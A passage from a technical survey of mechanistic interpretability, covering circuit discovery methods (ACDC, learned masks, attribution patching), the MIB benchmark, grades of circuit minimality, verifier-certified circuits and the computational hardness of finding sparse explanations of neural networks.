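Attribution graphs have the same difficulty. An AND latent that receives 1 from each of two sources and has a constant of −1 shows up with two equally strong edges, and a reader has to look at the constant to see that it needs both. The OR is harder to spot. We can write it as

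$$\min(1, z_1 + z_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_1 - z_2),$$

where the ReLU would be a latent that lowers the output when both sources are missing. On this prompt it is inactive, and the graph includes only active latents. The two sources therefore seem to have no connection to the output.

Attention can also create an OR. Suppose a head reads from two tokens that both carry the value 1 and ignores a third that carries 0. If we block one of the first two, its share of the attention moves to the other, and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each token is therefore close to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which computes the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly and so gives such tokens more credit. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM predicted the exact effects of single heads worse than plain attribution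 patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is partly expected, because the exact effect of removing one of two substitutes really is small, and GIM is designed to improve the quality of the whole circuit.

Another approach is to measure interactions directly. For the smooth function $z_1 z_2$ at (1, 1), removing either latent lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The individual effects add up to 2, and the second-order term for the pair corrects this total to 1. But 5,000 active latents form about 12.5 million pairs, and an interaction may involve more than two latents. Second derivatives also wouldn't help with the OR and AND above, because both functions are constant or linear around (1, 1).

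### Benchmarks

Scoring parts separately does not always identify the best circuit, even when the scores come from exact patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They scored the connections between components (edges) on four kinds of task and tested circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. For each size, they measured faithfulness with the same formula as Marks and colleagues, but gave the removed parts their values on a different prompt instead of their averages. One of the two summary scores is how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all sizes, so 0 is best.

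| Edge scores | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching was marginally the best method on GPT-2 but far worse than the methods that approximate it on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may have made its scores noisier. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. The results don't show which explanation is right. Integrated gradients was the best method on average. A method that learned to mask many edges together did well on the name task but scored only 0.20 on multiple choice.

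Learned masks have since improved. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train the ranking itself. Each part gets a score $s_i$, starting at zero. At every training step, the program picks a random budget $k$ and gives each part the weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. Each part's value then becomes a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its normal value and the rest from a different prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. A part's score therefore depends on how useful it is while many of the others are largely missing.

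This method is closely related to the simpler ones. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from this result.

When the paper came out in September 2026, the method led the MIB leaderboard on the benchmark's other summary score, the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes. It averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. The ranking is very good at finding parts that promote an answer, but the score doesn't show that these parts reproduce the model's behaviour.

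Arora and colleagues point out this problem and add that the score gives most of its weight to large circuits. They introduced another measure, which counts how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of part. The parts they tested included latents from autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, and they scored each reconstruction error separately.

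The method still produces a single ranking, so it can't solve the example where the best pair leaves out the best single latent. Such cases may be uncommon in the benchmark's tasks. When Arora and colleagues trained two older masking methods separately for each circuit size, the larger circuits contained almost all of the smaller ones, although the training didn't require this.

### When a short list of latents fails

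If the top 50 latents don't account for an output, the ranking may have put the wrong 50 at the top. The dictionary may also lack the directions that matter, or the network's computation may depend on too many features for any 50 to be enough.

We can test the dictionary without ranking anything, by keeping every latent and dropping only the reconstruction error. If the behaviour disappears, no choice of latents from that dictionary could have preserved it. The behaviour disappeared when Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, so the fault lay with the autoencoders.

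Another test is to hold the selection method fixed and change the dictionary. In the second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that carry a particular variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained a mask to select either ordinary coordinates or autoencoder latents, then swapped the selected parts between prompts and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For the answers to easy science questions in Gemma 2, swapping coordinates worked 82% of the time, averaged over the layers, and swapping latents worked 70% of the time. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 85% and 74%. Both masks were trained the same way, so the dictionary is probably the cause of the difference, although the latent mask may also be harder to train because it covers many more parts.

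A dictionary trained on suitable data can do better. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the known answers to build a reference dictionary for the name task. For example, its direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on sentences with that answer, minus the overall average. Using some autoencoders trained on sentences from the same task, they could edit the names in GPT-2's activations about as well as with the reference. They also report interpretable latents for the task in autoencoders trained on general web text, but don't make the same claim about editing with those. The faults described under dictionary learning, such as absorption, can also hide a feature from any ranking.

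The third possibility, that the output depends on many latents with small effects, is hard to establish. If 1,000 latents each contributed the same small amount to an output, the scores and the dictionary could both be perfect, and 50 latents would still account for only 5% of it. The top 50 would do no better than 50 chosen at random from the 1,000.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found such a pattern in a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating its internal state, without writing out any reasoning. They trained autoencoders on that state, set 50 latents to zero and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of valid paths for mazes and the share of correct cells for the other puzzles.

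| Puzzle | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid patterns) | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that the network's training method was responsible, because it computes gradients only for the last update of the state. They trained another version on Sudoku with gradients through all the updates. Removing latents lowered this version's accuracy much more, but the drop was almost the same for the top 50 latents (29.64 points) as for a random 50 (29.63 points). They conclude that the network spreads its computation across the whole state and doesn't rely on a small set of important features.

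The experiment can't rule out the other two explanations. Rodrigues and Kang ranked the latents by how strongly they activated, not by their estimated effect on the output, and a latent can activate strongly while its gradient is zero. They leave rankings by attribution to future work.

Their ablation also passes the edited code through the decoder and continues from the result, while the baseline is the untouched network. Unless they added the reconstruction error back, losing it affects the top-50 and random-50 ablations equally. That loss could account for most of the drop, which is the same in both to within a hundredth of a point. One could check by repeating the test with the error kept in place and the latents ranked by integrated gradients or a trained mask. If ablating the top 50 still caused no larger a drop than ablating a random 50, computation spread over many latents would be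 a more convincing explanation, though interactions like the OR could still hide a small set that matters.

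## Removing parts one at a time, and certifying the result

Pruning tests parts one at a time and keeps each removed part out during later tests, so it can detect parts that substitute for one another. Take the four latents with the clauses {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, where every latent has an ablation effect of zero on its own. If we test them in order, we can remove latent 1. Latent 2 must then stay, since no other remaining latent satisfies {1, 2}. We can remove latent 3, and latent 4 must then stay to satisfy {3, 4}. After four tests we have {2, 4}, which is one of the smallest sufficient sets.

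### ACDC

The best-known pruning tool for language models is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It prunes the connections between parts such as attention heads and MLP layers. The user supplies prompts that show a behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that doesn't, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works as follows:

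1. Start with every connection in place, and order the parts from the output back to the input.
2. At each part, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions agree.
4. If the divergence rose by less than $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
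5. Repeat for the remaining connections.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so a thousand removals could raise the divergence by almost $1000\tau$. The order of the tests can also change the result. Suppose three parts add 2, −1 and 5 to a score, for a total of 6, and we accept any circuit whose score is within 1 of that. Removing the 2 first would leave 4, so we keep it. Removing the −1 leaves 7, so we remove it. Removing the 5 would then leave 2, so we keep it and finish with two parts. But we could now remove the 2, because the 5 alone is within 1 of 6. If we had tested the −1 first, a single pass would have found this smaller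 circuit.

Conmy and colleagues report that the order of removal changed their results in one case. ACDC also tended to miss parts that work against the right answer, like the −1 here. In the name task, it found these "negative" heads only with very small thresholds, and not at all when it used the difference in logits instead of the KL divergence. The replacement values also had a large effect. On two small networks compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

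### Learned masks

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per connection, and a large model has millions of connections. Learned masks, which *Matryoshka attribution* also uses, replace each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 and adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent. In the version that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) describe in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, part $i$ receives

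$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the normal prompt, $\tilde y_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask. Training keeps the predictions close to the full model's while pushing the number of active connections down towards a target. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or no.

Fractional masks can satisfy every clause with a smaller total than any yes-or-no choice. Suppose we must keep at least one latent from each of the clauses {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any sufficient set then needs at least two latents. But if each latent has a mask of ½, the masks in each clause add up to 1, and the total over all three latents is only 1.5. Rounding these masks up keeps all three latents, one more than necessary, while rounding them down keeps none.

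Adding noise discourages such compromises. Bhaskar and colleagues compute each mask during training as

$$z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$

where $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution the training adjusts. Below $s = \tfrac1{12}$ the connection is fully off, and above $\tfrac{11}{12}$ it is fully on. If each of the three latents were simply on half the time, independently of the others, at least one clause would fail in half of the cases. Keeping two latents permanently on avoids this, so training has a reason to commit.

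On a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, they compared three methods at the same circuit size, using 200 examples:

| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Attribution patching on connections | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Learned masks | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

ACDC did worse than choosing at random between the two names in the sentence, which would give a divergence of 0.69. On simpler tasks the methods were closer. Learned masks also worked on CodeLlama-13B, where they kept 1,041 of 3.9 million connections. The resulting circuit evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model, but the two gave different answers on one example in ten.

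Training a mask does not guarantee a minimal result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used gates that are always fully on or off, with an artificial slope for gradient descent, so they avoided the final rounding. Their method still left a few parts with a negligible effect, and they removed some of these by hand. Researchers must also train a new mask for every behaviour, as *MechRL* (2026) points out. That paper explores whether an agent can instead learn a general procedure for removing connections.

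### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four levels of minimality. A faithful circuit is:

- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful
- *locally minimal* if removing any single part makes it unfaithful
- *subset-minimal* if removing any group of one or more parts makes it unfaithful
- *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit has fewer parts

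They illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0 .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The output is the XOR of all six parts. Since anything XORed with itself gives 0, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its parts equals $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

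The full network is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ changes the output to 0. It isn't locally minimal, because we can remove $v_6$ without any effect. That leaves $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, which is locally minimal. Removing $v_1$ changes the output, and so does removing any of the others, because that leaves its twin uncancelled. Hadad and colleagues present these five parts as merely quasi-minimal, but they also meet the stronger definition. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is locally minimal too.

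Neither is subset-minimal, since we could remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because it computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither part is enough alone. But the smallest circuit is $\{v_1\}$.

Pruning one part at a time can't get this circuit below five parts, whatever the order. Only $v_6$ can be removed first, and after that, removing any other single part breaks the circuit.

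### How many checks each method needs

The binary search of Adolfi and colleagues puts the $n$ parts in a list and looks for a $k$ where removing the first $k$ parts leaves a faithful circuit but removing the first $k+1$ doesn't. It starts by removing the first half. If the rest is faithful, the search continues further down the list, and if not, further up. Each check halves the range of possible $k$. Part $k+1$ is then a breaking point of the circuit left after removing the first $k$ parts.

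With the parts in the order $v_1, \dots, v_6$, the search tries removing $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, then only $v_1$. Both attempts fail, so it returns the full network. With the order $v_6, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5, v_1$, removing the first three parts works but removing the first four fails. This leaves the three-part circuit $\{v_4, v_5, v_1\}$, because the search happened to remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The weaker guarantee can therefore come with a smaller circuit.

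| Method | Guarantee | Checks for $n$ parts | Checks for 32,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal | about $\log_2 n$ | 15 |
| One pass | reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | $n$ | 32,000 |
| Repeated passes until nothing can go | locally minimal | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | up to 512 million |

Repeated passes take the most checks when each pass removes only one part. Checking every possible circuit would find the smallest one, but takes $2^n$ checks for a network with $n$ parts.

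### When adding parts never hurts

A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. The test for the networks made of clauses is monotonic, because an extra latent can't make a satisfied clause fail.

With a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy pruning always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$. Then some part $p$ is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the algorithm tested $p$, everything in $C'$ was still present, so the circuit without $p$ contained $C'$ and was faithful by monotonicity. The algorithm would therefore have removed $p$, which contradicts $p$ being in $C$.

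So for monotonic tests that take polynomial time, greedy pruning can quickly find a minimal circuit of any size, a problem that Adolfi and colleagues left open in general. That circuit can still be far from the smallest. Suppose a circuit must include at least one latent from each of 100 clauses, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and so on up to {1, 101}. If greedy pruning tests latent 1 first, it removes that latent and must then keep the other 100, even though latent 1 alone would have been enough.

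Tests on real networks are often not monotonic, since parts with opposite effects can cancel. Hadad and colleagues found a type of test that is monotonic under certain conditions. It requires the circuit to agree with the network on every input in a region $\mathcal{Z}$, whatever values the removed parts take from inputs in a region $\mathcal{Z}'$ that contains $\mathcal{Z}$. A removed part can have any of these values, but adding it to the circuit limits it to the value that the circuit computes for it. If that value was already allowed, adding the part creates no new cases to test.

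For this to work, the activations must also be *closed under concatenation*. If we take the values of some parts from one input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ and the values of other parts from another, some single input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ must produce the combination. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the input 1 activates the first and −1 activates the second, but no input activates both.

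### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

To show that a circuit is close to the smallest, we need evidence that no faithful circuit is much smaller. Monotonicity lets us get this evidence from *blocking sets*, which are sets of parts whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Otherwise the circuit would fit inside what remains after we remove the blocking set, and by monotonicity that remainder would be faithful.

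Conversely, a circuit that contains a part from every blocking set is faithful, because otherwise the parts outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets. In the networks made of clauses, each clause is a blocking set, which is why finding the smallest sufficient set of latents was a hitting-set problem.

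This *duality* is useful even if we know only some of the blocking sets. Any faithful circuit must contain a part from each of those sets, so it has at least as many parts as their smallest hitting set. Hadad and colleagues test removing each part, then each pair, and so on, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After each round, a solver finds the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets found so far. If this hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit, and otherwise its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

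For the clauses {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the method finds no blocking sets among the single latents and three among the six pairs. The set {2, 3} is a smallest hitting set and passes the test. Because no smaller hitting set exists, no single latent is enough. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers often handle large practical cases. The number of removals to test can be the bigger obstacle. A network with 34 parts has 6,579 sets of up to three parts, and each may need a slow check.

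The method can give a wrong answer if the test isn't monotonic. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ changes the output, so each is a blocking set by itself. The smallest hitting set for these blocking sets has five parts and is faithful, so the method would return five as the minimum, although the true minimum is one.

### Checking a whole region of inputs

All these algorithms depend on a test of faithfulness, and the usual test compares the circuit with the network on a list of examples. A *certified* circuit meets a stricter standard. For every input $x$ in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel, it must satisfy

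$$|f_C(x) - f_G(x)| \le \delta ,$$

where $f_G$ is the network's score for the correct class and $f_C$ is the circuit's.

To check this, Hadad and colleagues use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network for all inputs in a region. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit at the input, making one network that outputs both scores. The verifier then tries to prove that the scores never differ by more than $\delta$ in the region.

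A similar construction varies the values of the removed parts. The circuit always receives the original image, while the full network receives any image from the region and supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit. A circuit is *patching-robust* if its score stays within $\delta$ of the network's original score for all these values.

Both kinds of check are hard in general. If the region is small enough that every ReLU is either always on or always off, the network is linear there and easy to check. But each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so $k$ of them allow up to $2^k$ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, first bounds the output with straight lines, much as Ladner and Althoff did for autoencoders. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into two halves,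 one with an undecided ReLU on and one with it off, then bounds each half and repeats. This can take exponential time, so most checks had a limit of 45 seconds.

### The same problem for parts of the input

Researchers have studied a closely related problem for longer, in which the explanation is a set of input features instead of network parts. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for neural networks, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). This problem has the same "there exists a set, for all values" form as the search for global circuits.

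Fixing more features never invalidates a sufficient reason, so this test is monotonic. Greedy pruning therefore finds a subset-minimal reason with one check per feature, although each check is NP-hard for a neural network. Finding the smallest reason can take exponentially many such checks, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. They study networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, an additive structure that again makes sorting enough. They sort the features by how far changing each one could push the output towards a different prediction, and a binary search then finds the smallest reason with a logarithmic number of checks.

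Allowing some failures can make the problem harder, because it can destroy monotonicity. Suppose a bank approves every loan unless the applicant has debts and no income, and all four combinations of debts and income are equally likely. An applicant with debts and an income gets the loan. If we fix neither feature, the chance of approval is 75%. If we fix only the debts, it falls to 50%. If the required probability is 70%, the empty set is a valid explanation, but adding the debts makes it invalid.

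Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding even a subset-minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees. If we average over all inputs instead of explaining one, the test becomes monotonic again, because knowing more features can't make the prediction less certain on average. They prove that if a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution of inputs, greedy pruning then finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time, even for neural networks. The global problem is therefore easier than the local one here, the reverse of what Adolfi and colleagues found for sufficient circuits. The results differ because a global circuit had to match the network on every input, not just on average.

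### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues tested certified pruning on four small vision networks, each for a different dataset: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images, from which the network predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft). Pruning removed neurons from the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, from the other three.

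The experiments used the same one-pass algorithm with two different tests. The sampling version checked each removal only on the given images, three at a time, while the certified version checked the whole region around them. Both versions set removed parts to zero. In the table, "robust" means the verifier confirmed that the circuit agrees with the network over the whole region.

| Dataset (parts in network) | Robust, sampling | Robust, certified | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, certified | Seconds, sampling | Seconds, certified |
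|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB (48) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (8) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

The certified circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm accepts only removals that pass verification. They needed just one to three extra parts on average, but on MNIST they took about 2,000 times as long to find.

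The failure rate of the sampling version depends heavily on how strict the test is. When Hadad and colleagues required only that an MNIST circuit preserve half of the network's margin between the top two classes, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. When they kept the original standard but made the region five times as wide, none were robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 parts. A circuit fails if it has even one bad point in the region, so these figures don't measure how often the circuit and the network disagree. A fairer comparison would have given the sampling version many random points from the region, instead of only three images.

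The patching experiments had a similar outcome. The table gives the share of circuits that stayed accurate for all values the removed parts could take from the region.

| Dataset | Found with zeros | Found with averages | Certified | Size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 17.0 of 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 65.6 of 72 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 34.3 of 48 |
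| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5.4 of 8 |

The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zeros or averages, and the percentages exclude these circuits. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also contain nine-tenths of the network, so they explain little.

Patching-robustness can also be too easy to satisfy. The removed parts take their values from a region of images almost identical to the original, so they still carry most of the original's information. If the region contained only the original image, even an empty circuit would pass. On MNIST, halving the width of the region reduced the average size of a certified circuit from 17.0 parts to 11.3. In a later experiment that varied both the input and the removed parts, one of the certified circuits was empty.

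That later experiment compared the grades of minimality on 50 MNIST images. Greedy pruning found smaller circuits than binary search but took longer. The hitting-set method was the slowest, even though it considered only blocking sets of up to three neurons and ran on 14 processors in parallel. Some greedy circuits had exactly as many parts as the lower bound, which would make them the smallest possible if monotonicity holds. Hadad and colleagues chose regions that meet one of the conditions for monotonicity, but they don't report checking that the activations were closed under concatenation.

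The largest network in these experiments had 72 parts. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. Pruning also needs one verification per part, so a model with millions of connections would take weeks even if each check took only a second.

### Certifying stability instead

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) have already applied a different certificate to language models. *Certified Circuits* examines whether a circuit would change if the researcher had used slightly different examples to find it. They run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, leaving out each example with a fixed probability, and keep the parts it selects in nearly every run.

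With a deletion probability of 60% and a required selection rate of 95%, the guarantee covers one change to the dataset. Replacing one example doesn't affect the 60% of runs that delete it. At most 40% of runs can change, so a part that the method selected in 95% of runs still appears in at least 55%, which is a majority. The rates are estimates from the 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Covering more changes requires deleting more examples in each run, which works only with larger datasets.

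In GPT-2 Small, the stable circuits for the name task matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections. Reusing intermediate results kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single run. The method needs no verifier, because it treats the discovery algorithm as a black box.

But a stable circuit needn't be faithful, since a discovery method that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass this test. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits often behaved differently from the network. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that called every image a crocodile would have scored 100%, just as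 the spam circuit with no hidden neurons succeeded by always giving the same answer.

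## Whether trained networks are as hard as the worst case

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds the sparsest code, the best dictionary or the smallest circuit in every case. It is tempting to conclude that tools can't find good sparse explanations of actual language models, but this takes three further premises:

1. The formal problem is the one that researchers need to solve.
2. Trained networks include hard instances of it.
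3. An answer close to the best one isn't good enough.

### Whether researchers need the smallest set

Researchers may be content with a circuit that has some useful property, whatever its size. Adolfi and colleagues recommend designing easier questions for particular uses, as they did with quasi-minimal circuits. But people can only read a short explanation, and a quasi-minimal circuit may contain almost the whole network. Requiring a faithful circuit to have at most 50 parts makes the problem NP-complete again.

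A more basic objection is that a network may use many parts on every input. Engineers can understand an operating system that uses thousands of components for one task, because the total number of components is manageable and each has a known job. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and uses 300 of them at a time. A dictionary with 1,000 columns would need 300 of them to describe each input. A far larger dictionary, with a column for each common combination of features, would give shorter descriptions, but a person would have to learn many more columns. If networks work like this, finding the shortest description of each input is the wrong goal, regardless of how hard it is.

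Superposition gives some reason to expect short lists of active features. The known methods for fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons rely on few of those computations being in use at once. But this doesn't tell us the actual number, which could be in the hundreds.

### Large problems that are easy

The second premise is harder to assess, because computers often solve very large instances of NP-hard problems. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026, *Computational foundations of the human world*), yet SAT programs regularly solve chip-design problems with millions of variables. They guess the value of a variable and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they record the combination of guesses that caused it so they never try it again. This works well when a few variables determine most of the others.

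The size of a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty, because the same programs can fail on tiny problems without that kind of structure. One example is proving that 20 pigeons don't fit into 19 holes with one pigeon per hole. This takes only 380 yes-or-no variables, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for the type of reasoning standard SAT programs use, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

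Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers on local circuit problems, but translating a language model directly into logical conditions would produce an enormous problem. Expressing one 8-bit multiplication by a fixed weight takes perhaps 300 conditions. GPT-2 Small does about 85 million multiplications per token in its layers, so each token would need roughly 25 billion conditions. The approach is more realistic for small networks, or for a few coarse parts whose interactions researchers have already measured.

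Training may also leave structure that a search could use. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) conjecture that networks organise features in a hierarchy from coarse to fine, like the data they learn from. They note that activations barely vary along some directions, and take this as a sign that a network treats much fine detail as noise. If they're right, a program could search among coarse features first and ignore most of the rest. The paper is a research proposal, and they don't yet have a method for this search.

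*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives more direct evidence of structure, since it found that ordinary neurons describe circuits about as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. But a few important parts can still interact in complicated ways, as in the AND-of-ORs network.

### When random problems are hard

Another way to test the second premise is to ask whether *typical* problems are hard, when we draw them at random from some stated distribution. The best-studied case is the coding problem, which statisticians call *sparse linear regression*. They write it as

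$$y = Xw + \text{noise},$$

where $y$ is the activation, $X$ the dictionary and $w$ a code with $k$ non-zero weights. Each dimension of the activation counts as one measurement.

*The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) showed that, if several conjectures hold, no algorithm is faster in the worst case than trying every set of $k$ columns. These conjectures are stronger than P ≠ NP, so the result is less secure than NP-hardness. *Distributional Hardness Against Preconditioned Lasso via Erasure-Robust Designs* (2022) reported that nobody had yet used a standard conjecture to prove that the problem is hard for random data with correlated columns.

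Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, did so using lattices. A lattice is the set of points we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In the version they use, someone multiplies each of $d$ basis vectors by 1 or −1, adds them up, and shifts the result slightly. The task is to recover the signs. The reduction turns this into a search for a sparse code:

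1. Divide the $d$ signs into $k$ blocks. For example, 12 signs make four blocks of three.
2. Give each block one column for every possible pattern of its signs. Three signs have eight patterns, so the example has 32 columns.
3. Add measurements that force the weights in each block to add up to 1.
4. A code with only $k$ non-zero weights must then use exactly one column from each block, with a weight of 1. Its columns spell out a choice for every sign.

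The other measurements are random mixtures of the lattice coordinates. Gupte and colleagues can also start from the random lattice problems that cryptographers use. This gives a distribution of regression problems that is hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers depend on similar assumptions.

This result requires a dictionary with strongly dependent columns, for which L1 relaxation has no useful guarantee, but enough measurements to determine the right code. For essentially independent random columns, Gupte and colleagues prove hardness only when there are fewer than about $k \log n$ measurements, where $k$ of the $n$ columns are active. Many codes then fit, and finding even one of them is hard. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, 50 of them active, would probably be outside this range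 if its dictionary resembled a random one, because $k \log n$ is about 485 and the model's activations provide 2,304 measurements, one per dimension.

Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the active columns are a uniformly random set. It accurately predicts the noise-free activation for almost any dictionary, no matter how dependent its columns are. The number of measurements it needs depends mainly on $k$ and only slightly on the number of columns. They conclude that any hard case must tie the code to the dictionary in an adversarial way.

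The lattice construction restricts which columns can be used together, because the code has to use one column from each block. With 20 large blocks, 20 columns picked at random would all come from different blocks only about once in 43 million attempts. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

Language models fit neither description well. Their features aren't active at random, and many exclude one another, such as the features for different days of the week. This exclusion resembles the rule of one column per block, but the hardness also comes from the lattice, and there is no evidence that training produces columns built from one.

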